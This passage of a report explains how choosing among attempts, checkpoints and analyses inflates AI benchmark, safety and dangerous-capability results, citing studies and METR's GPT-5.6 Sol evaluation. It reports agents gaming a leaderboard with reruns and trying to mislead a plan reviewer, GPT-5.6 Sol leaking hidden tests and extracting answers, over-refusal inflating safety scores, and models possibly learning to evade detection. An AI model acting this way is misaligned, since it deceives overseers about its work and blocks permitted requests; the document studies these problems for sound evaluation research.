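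The development scores were much too high, but they were still useful for choosing among attempts. On the hidden cases, a random attempt averaged 25.8, the attempt with the best development score 32.2, and the attempt with the best hidden score 38.0. Choosing by development score gained 6.4 points, about half of what a perfect choice would have gained. That fraction is probably an underestimate, because the best hidden score is partly luck. When the researchers tested the building designs on 16 new buildings, the attempts with the best development scores did slightly better than those with the best original hidden scores.

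Choosing the attempt with the highest development score gained almost the same amount in all three groups of tasks, but the gain varied within the groups. Choosing this way captured a smaller share of the possible gain on tasks where development scores exceeded hidden scores by more (rank correlation −0.81). On the task with unseen machines, every attempt had a perfect development score, so choosing by that score gained nothing.

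Further checks on the visible cases didn't solve the problem. In one experiment, researchers gave agents an extra hour to improve finished work. They told half of them to compare every change with the original on the visible cases, and to keep the original if no change did better. These agents kept the original about seven times as often as the others, but their average hidden score was no higher. When the extra hour made the work worse, the development score usually stayed the same or rose. The models also failed to predict the size of the gap. After reading the logs of their own runs, they estimated it at 5.5 points on average.

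In a rough check of the per-task results, harder tasks (those with lower average hidden scores) had slightly smaller gaps, if anything. Across the 21 tasks, the rank correlation between the average hidden score and the gap is about 0.2. The two tasks with the lowest hidden scores, 6.1 and 10.2, had gaps of −2.6 and 0.0, while the task with the highest hidden score, 43.9, had a gap of 34.9.

This evidence doesn't cover easy tasks, because Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a leading agent averaged two-thirds of the way to the estimated ceiling. The ceilings also mean different things on different tasks, so a hidden score of 10 on one isn't exactly comparable with 10 on another. The relation between visible and hidden cases still explains the gaps much better than the scores do.

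### Tasks that take hours

Long tasks present a different problem, because the builder can't afford many of them. An attempt at one OWE-Bench task with Claude Fable 5.2, the highest-scoring model, cost an average of $105 in model use. At that price, comparing twenty versions of an agent, with one attempt per task, would cost about $55,000 for all 26 tasks and about $420,000 for 200 such tasks.

If the 26 tasks were pass-or-fail and all twenty versions had a true score of 50%, the best version would score about 18 points too high, assuming independent errors. On a benchmark this small, the distortion is much larger relative to the true score when the success rate is low. If every version had a true score of 5%, the best would solve an average of 3.7 of the 26 tasks, or 14%, which is nearly three times its true score.

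OWE-Bench reduces this noise by giving partial credit and averaging eight attempts per task, but Claude Fable 5.2's 10.4-point lead over GPT-6 Astra still has a 95% interval from 3.7 to 17.1 points. If twenty equally good agents varied from task to task as much as these two models did, the highest score among them would be about 4.5 points too high. Running all twenty agents eight times on each task would cost about $437,000.

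Further attempts at the same tasks would help little, because almost all of the remaining uncertainty came from having only 26 tasks. When Cole and colleagues allowed for variation between attempts as well as between tasks, the intervals around the models' scores changed by at most 0.3 points.

Long tasks can still have large samples. One OWE-Bench task gives an agent up to 17.5 hours of training time to improve a model's chess, then tests the model on 1,000 hidden puzzles, and the gap was 0.1 points. Luck matters less in choosing between solutions to a task when the task has more cases, and in choosing between agents when there are more tasks. Small development sets are probably part of why gains in AgentSWE were smaller on test data than on development data. The Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench often have far more cases, but the reliability of a comparison between agents still depends on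 the number of competitions.

Shortening runs to get more candidates from a fixed budget lowered scores when Cole and colleagues tested it on five tasks with two models. One full-length run scored 5.7 points higher on average than the better of two half-length runs, chosen by development score. Halving the run time lowered the score by 9.7 points, and choosing between two runs recovered only 4.0.

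If adding tasks is too expensive, comparing fewer versions also limits the inflation. With 26 pass-or-fail tasks and a true score of 50%, comparing three equally good versions instead of twenty lowers the expected inflation from about 18 percentage points to about 8. The builder would need about 127 tasks to get the same reduction while still comparing twenty versions.

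## Judging a claim that a model has been made safer

When developers try to make a language model safer, they often train several versions and keep the one that fails least often in testing. A failure might be an answer that helps with a crime, or a false statement that pleases the user. The chosen version's failure rate looks lower than it really is, because choosing this way favors versions that got lucky on the test prompts. The problem is worst when failures are rare, since a model that fails on one prompt in a hundred can easily appear never to fail.

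### No failures in 300 prompts

Suppose a checkpoint fails on 1% of prompts. The chance that it passes a test of 300 independent prompts without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. If a developer tests ten such checkpoints and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes every prompt is 1 − (1 − 0.049)¹⁰, or about 40%. The developer would probably release that one, and it would still fail about 1,000 times in 100,000 requests like those in the test.

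Even when no checkpoint is perfect, the best one looks much safer than it is. Each checkpoint fails three times on average, but the lowest of the ten counts averages about 0.7. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest count therefore understates its expected failures by about three-quarters.

A perfect record does limit how high the true failure rate is likely to be. For a single checkpoint, the 95% upper bound is the failure rate p at which the chance of a perfect record is only 5%. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives a p of about 1%. For the best of ten, the chance that at least one checkpoint gets a perfect record must be 5%, so the chance for each is about 0.51%. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.0051 gives a p of about 1.7%.

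| Checkpoints tested | Chance that at least one looks perfect if all fail on 1% | Upper bound after no failures in 300 | Prompts needed for a bound of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9% | 1.0% | 299 |
| 3 | 14% | 1.3% | 406 |
| 10 | 40% | 1.7% | 525 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.5% | 754 |

For K checkpoints and n prompts, the bound is roughly (3 + ln K)/n. It grows slowly with K for the same reason as the inflation of the best development score. Checkpoints from one training run often fail on the same prompts, which lowers the 40%, to 4.9% if their results are identical. The bound hardly depends on this overlap. Allowing each of the ten checkpoints an error probability of exactly 0.5% gives a bound of 1.75%, which holds for any correlation between them.

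The developer can restore the 1% bound by testing only the chosen checkpoint on 300 new prompts. If it passes them all, the single-checkpoint bound applies, because those prompts had no part in the choice. Testing all ten checkpoints on 525 prompts would give the same bound but require 2,250 additional answers rather than 300. Either way, the bound covers only prompts from the same source. A model that never fails on 300 plainly worded harmful requests may fail often when someone disguises them.

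### Agents that searched for safer training methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this kind of search to AI agents. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, where two of the three researchers have affiliations. They looked for ways to retrain small open models so as to reduce ten kinds of failure:

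- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's false belief
- compliance with jailbreaks, which are harmful requests in a disguise meant to get past a model's refusals
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output
- power seeking
- deception
- hallucination, here meaning claims that a given source doesn't support
- social bias
- privacy violations
- reward hacking, or exploiting a flawed measure of success
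- concealing uncertainty

For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. Agents saw the benchmarks' names but never their test cases. A shared leaderboard ranked the methods.

The ranking used the share of the possible improvement that each method achieved. If a model's safety score rises from 60% to 70%, the method has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a lucky result on one benchmark can't make up for no progress on another.

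They also kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents and audited the resulting models with Petri. In a Petri audit, an auditor model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test. A judge model then rates the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge.

The study is unusually clear about what each measurement was for.

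| Measurement | What it influenced | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five tuned benchmarks | The agents' search and the ranking | How far the search got, with some luck included |
| Hidden benchmark | Which of the leading methods went on to Petri and to larger models | Whether the top-ranked method works on other cases |
| Petri, in the ten single-failure runs | Nothing | Whether the chosen method works in new conversations |

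On the hidden benchmarks, the method at the top of the leaderboard beat the original model for all ten failures. The leaderboard used only scores from the tuned benchmarks, so selection on the hidden cases did not inflate this result. If the methods had no effect on the hidden benchmarks, the chance of improvement for all ten failures would be about one in a thousand.

The hidden benchmarks differed in how new they were to the agents. Most came from different data sets than the ones the agents had tuned on, but the one for power seeking used unseen games from a benchmark they had tuned on, and the one for privacy used a different part of the same source as the tuned benchmark. The researchers required each hidden benchmark to test the same mechanism as the tuned one, so a method that stops a model from lying under pressure, for example, didn't also have to stop it from lying on instruction.

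The chosen methods still produced gains on the hidden benchmarks when applied to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. This evidence is slightly less independent, because the methods had been picked by their scores on the same hidden cases. The choice was among the top three on each leaderboard, so it should have inflated the gains only a little. Picking the highest scorer of three equally good methods would add at most about 3 points, assuming 200 cases and independent errors.

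The Petri audits avoid this problem. The retrained models did better than the originals on almost every failure in conversations of one, three and five turns, and the larger models showed the same pattern. The audits still used the benchmarks' definition of each failure, since the researchers told the auditor to provoke the behavior that the benchmarks measured. Language models graded both the audits and some of the tuned benchmarks, so if these judges miss the same failures, that could have improved a method's results on both.

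Selection may also have lowered the starting scores. For each failure, Chen and colleagues chose a model with a lot of room to improve on the benchmarks, and a model can score low partly by chance. If five equally safe models had each faced 800 cases, the worst score would be about 2 points too low on average. Real differences between the models would make this bias smaller, and it shouldn't affect the Petri comparisons.

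All ten chosen methods also scored lower on IFEval, the test of instruction following, and five of them fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop was within its margin of error, but ten drops out of ten are as unlikely to happen by chance as ten improvements out of ten. A method failed the researchers' check on general ability only if a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points.

### How much the tuned score predicted

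For two of the failures, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard, with 100 three-turn conversations each. They included only methods that had improved every tuned benchmark. A lower audit score indicates a safer model.

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| One-tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
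| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Almost all the benefit came from moving from the bottom of the leaderboard to the middle. In the audit, the top-ranked method for deception did no better than a mid-ranked one, and the bottom-ranked method made the model worse than before training, even though its scores had risen on the benchmarks used for tuning.

Selection luck would produce this kind of flattening. Chen and colleagues suggest other explanations. There may be nothing more to learn from the tuned benchmarks beyond a certain point, or 30 minutes of training may not be enough to make such small models much safer. The benefit may even keep growing, but too slowly for the experiment to detect. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities with only four methods for each of two failures.

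Two extra runs, in which an agent could train only methods that a judge considered novel, are a similar reason for caution. The winning methods scored as well as or better than the earlier winners on the tuned benchmarks. In the audits, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the earlier winner, but the one for sycophancy was worse than its earlier counterpart and barely improved on the original model.

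Tuning on several benchmarks at once seems to have been essential. In one experiment, a team of agents saw scores from only one prompt-injection benchmark. The researchers then retrained the winning method from its code and scored it on the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| The one the agents tuned on | 70.9% |
| First unseen benchmark | −11.9% |
| Second unseen benchmark | 2.0% |

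The researchers had trained the model again, so a lucky training run can't explain the 70.9%. The method did improve the model on that benchmark, but most of what the model learned was specific to that benchmark. A larger test set of the same kind wouldn't have exposed this problem, which resembles the earlier case of models trained for multiple-choice questions.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks had the same outcome. Each of three eight-agent teams tuned on a different benchmark, and together they trained and scored 453 methods. The typical agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT. When the researchers tested each team's winning method on benchmarks the team had not used, the average change was within 3 points of zero.

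Refusing more requests was the easiest way to raise a single score. On StrongREJECT, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 95% of the gap, compared with 43% for methods that passed the check on refusals. In the worst case, the model complied with 6% of harmless requests, far below the 58% needed to pass. Judging a claim of improved safety therefore requires measuring how often the model complies with harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

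### The best of 150 methods

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents with people. They collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours for each idea, and used the ideas to train models. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven.

The researchers warn that this result is biased, because the agents' score is the best of roughly 150 noisy ones. If all the methods were equally good and had independent errors, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard errors too high. Under the same assumptions, the human score would be only about one standard error too high, because it was the best of about four ideas per failure. The researchers also trained each human idea with three random seeds.

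Feedback probably matters more than luck here. The agents saw their scores after every attempt, while the human researchers submitted a plan and could not revise it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero. The score is a geometric mean, so it is zero if even one benchmark doesn't improve. An agent that scored zero could find the benchmark that hadn't improved and revise its approach. The researchers who ran the study don't treat this as a direct contest, and the comparison is weak evidence about who has the better ideas. Their hidden-benchmark and Petri results don't depend on it.

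Some agents tried to exploit the noise. The researchers used Claude models to look for cheating in the records of all 1,601 proposed methods and confirmed it in 39. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a higher score, which one agent described in its reasoning as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 reached the top three of a leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. None became a method that the study reports.

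If two runs of the same method have independent errors, the better score is too high by 0.56 standard errors on average. Choosing the top score among 150 different methods introduces the same bias on a larger scale, even if nobody means to cheat, so banning reruns doesn't remove it. The reruns would even have been useful if the leaderboard had averaged them with the first results.

In ten of the remaining cases, agents built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of these reached the top three. Some cases fell into more than one group. The count covers only cheating that the monitor could recognize, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

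### When the audit becomes the target

In a later set of runs, the agents tuned directly on Petri and worked on ten kinds of failure at once, a slightly different list that included child safety and help with self-harm. Twelve agents spent a week on each of two larger models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, and every version they submitted went through 548 conversations designed to provoke failures. The average harm score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for GLM-4-32B and from 6.54 to 4.30 for Qwen2.5-72B.

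These are development scores because the search used Petri's scores both as a guide and to choose the winner. Petri had been an independent test in the single-failure runs, but it could not be one here. The final scores come from repeat audits, which may have reduced the effect of luck. But the methods could still have adapted to this auditor's typical prompts and to the behaviors that typically lower this judge's scores. Confirming the improvement would require a different audit or human testers.

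Selection also affected the check on harmless requests. The researchers rejected a version if it refused such requests measurably more than the original model did, and most rejected versions failed this check. They rated excessive refusal from 1 to 10 and set each limit at the top of the original model's margin of error. A version failed only if its whole margin of error was above the limit.

| Model | Limit | Winner's rating | Winner's margin of error |
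|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 1.024 | 1.047 | 1.024 to 1.071 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.005 | 1.015 | 1.004 to 1.030 |

Both winners exceeded the limit by a tiny amount on a ten-point scale, and passed because the lower end of the margin of error just reached it. But when hundreds of versions compete and the models that refuse more score highest, the audit is likely to have underestimated the winner's refusals by chance.

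The same reservation applies to the study's most striking result. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the best set, with only about 2,400 examples, gave the checkpoint a Petri alignment score of 65%, close to the released Opus 4.8's 72%. But the 65% is the highest of more than 50 scores on the audit that guided the search, and the released model did not come from that search, so the 7-point gap could well be wider on a new audit.

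### Safety scores that move for other reasons

A developer can find a flattering safety score without a long search, because safety scores change with details that seem unimportant. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. They fine-tuned two small open models on two collections of ordinary instructions, repeating each run with five random seeds. They then gave the models 440 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and counted how many the models fulfilled.

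A Llama model fulfilled 73% or 82% of the requests after the same training, depending on the seed. A developer could therefore report only the more favorable result. The nine-point gap was the widest among at least 20 combinations of model, data and training length, so it overstates the typical difference between seeds. Part of it also came from randomness in the answers. One fine-tuned model refused to write a racist message in one run and wrote it in the next.

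Fine-tuning on harmless data made both open models fulfil substantially more harmful requests with every seed, so the main finding doesn't depend on the choice of seed. Variation between seeds matters more when comparing two safety methods that differ by a few points. For example, in Fraser and colleagues' data, the Llama models were more harmful on average when their output was sampled more randomly, but a researcher who used only one seed might have found the opposite.

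The choice of benchmark can reverse a conclusion too. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, from the same group, tested this in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers much less often than the original on SORRY-Bench but more often on BeaverTails-Intent, a set of 500 harmful prompts, even though the same program judged the answers to both.

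Suppose a safety method has no effect and a developer tries it on four benchmarks with independent results. If each score is equally likely to rise or fall, the chance that at least one improves is 15 in 16. A reader should therefore ask whether the developer ran any benchmarks that the paper doesn't report.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also selected among checkpoints when they tested SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts a fine-tuned model to preserve its safety training. For each model and task, they reported two checkpoints out of 20 combinations of settings and training length, one with the highest accuracy and one with the lowest rate of harmful answers. They apparently used the same safety prompts to choose the second checkpoint and to report its score.

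| Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.5% | 6.9% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| SafeLoRA, safest checkpoint | 49.7% | 2.5% |

With the study's 1,840 safety prompts, a rate of about 3% has a standard error of 0.4 points. If the 20 checkpoints were equally safe and had independent errors, the lowest measured rate would be about 0.7 points below the true rate. That is as large as the difference between the last two rows, so the developer might give up 18 points of accuracy for a safety gain that is only luck. The drop from 6.9% to 3.2% is too large to be luck, and the checkpoint with 3.2% was selected for accuracy rather than safety.

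Selection can also make a negative result more convincing, if a method does no better despite the advantage selection gives it. When the researchers fine-tuned another model, Qwen-3-8B, on science questions, the safest of 20 SafeLoRA checkpoints gave harmful answers to 6.6% of prompts, compared with 5.7% after ordinary fine-tuning.

The measured change in safety also depends on which classifier judges the answers. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3, which labels answers as safe or unsafe, with SORRY-Bench's own classifier, which detects whether the model did what the user asked. As they trained the smallest Llama model for longer on general instructions, Llama Guard 3 labeled fewer answers unsafe, while SORRY-Bench's classifier detected more compliance. The two measure different things, since a model can respond to a harmful request with a safe answer, but a developer could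 present either trend as the result.

Safety classifiers can also fail on answers unlike their training data. After training on multiple-choice questions, some models responded to safety prompts with a single letter, and Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe. The most accurate Qwen-3-4B checkpoint had a harmfulness rate of 48.7%, up from 27.0% before training, although the researchers attribute such jumps largely to lost coherence. The classifier's mistakes made the model look more dangerous in this case, but searching for the lowest harmfulness score would favor the opposite mistake, where the classifier labels harmful answers safe.

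### A test set that earlier runs had used

Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, disclose a kind of reuse that readers usually can't see. They tried to make VibeThinker-3B, a small model trained for mathematical reasoning, refuse harmful requests more often. Their method, ESPG, makes many small random changes to the model's parameters, moves the model towards the changes that improve its safety ratings, and limits how far it drifts from the original. They measured the result on 200 test prompts, with eight answers to each.

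The share of unsafe responses fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, a drop of 5.5 points (95% interval 3.5 to 7.6). The researchers had kept the 200 prompts out of training and routine validation, but they report having checked earlier exploratory runs on those prompts, and they call for confirmation on an independent test set.

The interval implies a standard error of about one point. If the researchers had tried 20 equally good versions on these prompts and kept the best one, luck would have added about 2 points to the apparent drop. They don't say how many earlier runs they did, but luck with the prompts alone is unlikely to account for all 5.5 points. If they used the earlier results to redesign the method, the effect of reusing the prompts could be larger than this estimate.

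Other weaknesses may matter more. Latif and colleagues trained each version only once, so the interval doesn't cover variation between seeds, which Fraser and colleagues found can be several points. Claude Opus 4.8 also judged the answers in both training and the test, so ESPG may have learned to satisfy this particular judge.

A single safety evaluation can easily mislead. The researchers scored the same models twice, using settings that should have made the answers repeatable. The model trained with GRPO, a rival method, scored 3.0 points less safe than the original in one evaluation and 5.5 points safer in the other. In the main test, which used eight answers per prompt, the difference was only 0.2 points. A developer who had run only the more favorable evaluation could have reported that GRPO made the model safer.

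Evaluators can also choose how to count unfinished answers, which affects the unsafe rate. On another set of 1,200 harmful prompts, the original VibeThinker-3B finished only 64% of its answers, and 18.3% of those were unsafe. Counting unfinished answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%, although a model that runs out of space hasn't refused anything. Latif and colleagues report the share of completed answers next to the unsafe rate, so readers can see how many answers the rate leaves out.

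Tests against a fixed set of attacks can't show that a defence will hold against people who adapt their attacks to it. Latif and colleagues tested the effect of wording alone by rewriting harmful requests in 20 styles. Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of the requests rewritten in the most effective style. Picking the highest of 20 results could inflate that rate by chance, but only by a few points. An attacker can also try all 20 styles and use the one that works best, so the highest rate is closer than the average to the risk from a determined attacker.

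## Judging a claim that a model is not dangerous

Before releasing a powerful model, a developer may argue that it can't do some dangerous task well enough to matter, such as helping a beginner produce a virus or breaking into a company's network. The usual evidence is a low score on a test of that ability. If evaluators try many prompts and report the highest score, luck makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution. They understate the danger if they try too few prompts or report the lowest score.

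*Elicitation* means trying to get a model's best performance on a task, through prompts, tools or further training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. A developer who tests a model only with plain questions and answers can therefore miss much of what a skilled attacker could get it to do.

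The table shows how common choices affect three kinds of claim.

| Claim | What someone selects | Who selects it | How the danger looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low harmful ability | The best of many prompts, tools or attempts | Evaluator | Too high for that setting |
| Low harmful ability | The default setting, or the one with the lowest score | Developer or evaluator | Too low |
| Low misbehavior | The model version that fails least often on the tests | Developer | Too low |
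| Low misbehavior | The worst conversations that testers could provoke | Auditor | Too high for ordinary use |
| Effective safeguard | The defence that stops the most attacks in a fixed set | Developer | Too low |
| Effective safeguard | The most successful of many attacks | Attack tester | Too high for that attack, perhaps too low for a better attacker |

The highest score is a cautious estimate only for the settings that the evaluators tried. An evaluator can report both the winning prompt's development score and its score on fresh cases. In the earlier example of twenty unequal prompts with true scores around 50%, the development score overstates the true score of the best prompt by 3.9 points on average, and the fresh score understates it by 1.9 points.

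Neither score accounts for a technique that nobody tried. If a search tool would raise the model's score to 70%, running the same twenty prompts on 10,000 cases without the tool would only measure the model's lower ability more precisely. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* calls how close evaluators come to a model's limit "a messy empirical question".

Evaluators must also decide how many attempts to count. UK AISI mainly reports pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts, according to its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. A model with a 10% chance of solving each task on each attempt has a pass@5 of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. That is a fair measure of the risk from an attacker who can recognize a success and keep trying, but it overstates the risk from one who gets a single attempt. If a danger threshold assumes five attempts,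 a developer who compares it with this model's single-attempt score understates the danger by a factor of about four.

Elicitation can overfit like any other tuning. METR (2024), a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, advises evaluators to improve the agent on a development set and then not correct real failures at test time. Evaluators may still fix spurious failures, for example by repairing the problem and running the task again. This keeps them from tuning on the test set and from counting a software fault as a lack of ability.

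### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks, partly to find out whether the model could fully automate AI research. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model completes half the time.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted such attempts.

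| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the four tasks, and 70% if cheating counts as success. These rates fall on both sides of 50%, so the choice of rule can move the time horizon by many hours.

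Each rule makes an assumption about the tasks on which the model cheated. Counting them as failures assumes the model couldn't have done them honestly, although it may have cheated only because cheating was easier. Counting them as successes treats finding a loophole as equivalent to doing the work. Discarding them assumes the model would have done about as well on them as on the similar tasks that remain, which is too generous if it cheated mainly when it was stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

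The interval for the standard method, 5 to 40 hours, excludes both of the other estimates. It accounts for random variation under one counting rule but not for the choice of rule, which here changes the result by a factor of more than 20. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

A standard method keeps an evaluator from picking a convenient number after seeing the results, but here it gives the most reassuring of the three numbers, 11.3 hours. METR published all three and said that none was a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that the model could not fully automate AI research on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. Citing 11.3 hours as proof of limited ability therefore gives the number more weight than METR did.

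METR had estimated the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, much more precisely, at 162 minutes with a range of 75 to 350. It judged that model a low-risk incremental improvement. Cheating is also a problem in other tests of agents, and evaluators at NIST, the US standards institute, built a tool to search their old transcripts for it.

### A biology trial with few successes

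Analysts also have to choose which outcome to emphasize. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether language models help beginners in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to have access to either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For eight weeks, they worked alone on five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

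The primary outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completion of all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models succeeded, compared with five of the 76 without them. After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model that combined results from all five tasks.

| Analysis | With models | Internet only | Ratio | Evidence |
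|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks (primary outcome) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Typical task, estimated after the trial | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

The results in the first and last rows are compatible. Both intervals include 1, meaning no effect, and both happen to end at 2.62. But a developer could quote the first row as evidence of no danger, and a critic could quote the last as evidence that models increase success by 40%.

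The significant P value for growing cells overstates the evidence that models had an effect. The researchers tested four tasks, so even if models had no effect, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be up to about 19% if the tests were independent. The result also appears only when the analysis excludes people who missed too many sessions. The two groups lost similar numbers, 13 and 12, so attendance probably didn't create the difference, but random assignment no longer guarantees that the remaining groups are comparable.

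The primary result is weak evidence too, because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They calculated that, at the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would raise success from 6.6% to about 12.4%.

The estimate of 1.42 came from an analysis that the researchers added after the trial. But they used cross-validation to select the statistical model, and the alternatives gave similar combined estimates. People with language models were also ahead at 21 of 22 steps in the laboratory work, though these leads aren't independent evidence, because nobody can reach a later step without passing the earlier ones. Together, the results make a modest benefit more likely than none and a very large one unlikely.

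After the trial, the researchers also lowered the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original requirement, which could have affected the results. They did this before learning who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the threshold to favor either one.

Elicitation was limited. Participants had four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis. Better-prepared users might have got more help. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, which made it easier than a real project. They also switched off the models' safety classifiers, so the results don't depend on that safeguard. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case. The trial used models available by August 2025, so it can't by itself support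 a claim about a model released a year later.

### What developers disclose

A reader needs to know which version of a model the evaluators tested, whether safety tests guided its training, which tests stayed unseen, and who chose the reported results. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol covers some of this. OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, and let it read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. METR chose its own tasks and reported its own results, but also relied on benchmark scores and accounts of internal incidents that OpenAI provided.

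METR praises OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought. If a developer punished a model for writing down bad intentions, the model might learn to stop writing them down, and its reasoning would no longer be useful as a test. METR's report doesn't say how many checkpoints OpenAI tested for alignment, whether the results guided training, or whether OpenAI had used the same tests on earlier models.

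The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, compares eight developers in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It says that in evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported using flexible token limits for cyber tests and gave pass@5 results for tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. These details help a reader judge how hard Anthropic searched for dangerous abilities, but they don't show whether it used tests of misbehavior to choose among versions of the model.

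A pass can mean something very different depending on how many versions were rejected. Suppose a test catches 90% of misbehaving versions and passes all the others.

| Of 100 versions | Well-behaved, pass | Misbehave, pass | Fail | Share of passing versions that misbehave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 misbehave | 90 | 1 | 9 | 1% |
| 90 misbehave | 10 | 9 | 81 | 47% |

A released model gets the same perfect result whether it behaves well or misbehaves in ways the test misses. Repeating the test won't help if it misses the same kind of misbehavior every time. A developer who reuses one alignment test over several generations of models may have the same problem, because they will keep any training method that produces misbehavior the test can't detect.

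GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and attempts to conceal misbehavior were fairly obvious. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more worried if later models show far less misbehavior, since those models may have learned to avoid detection.

### What the European and American guidance asks for

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool, written by 13 independent experts, to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The part that covers the most advanced models is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Developers who sign it make several commitments about how they evaluate models:

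- **Validity.** Results must be accurate in the test setting, suitable as a guide to behavior outside it, and reproducible.
- **Elicitation.** Evaluators must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and the tools that the model is likely to have in use. They must also reduce the risk that a model underperforms on purpose.
- **Safeguards.** Tests must include attacks, such as jailbreaks or further training that removes the protections.
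- **Access.** Where appropriate, evaluators get the version with the fewest safeguards. The code treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations.
- **Outside tests.** Developers may not store or analyze an outside evaluator's test inputs or outputs without permission.

The chapter's glossary gives "preventing use of test data in training" as one way to show that results are accurate. Neither that definition nor the appendix on evaluations mentions using test scores to choose prompts or checkpoints. A developer could therefore keep every test case out of the training data and still tune on the test.

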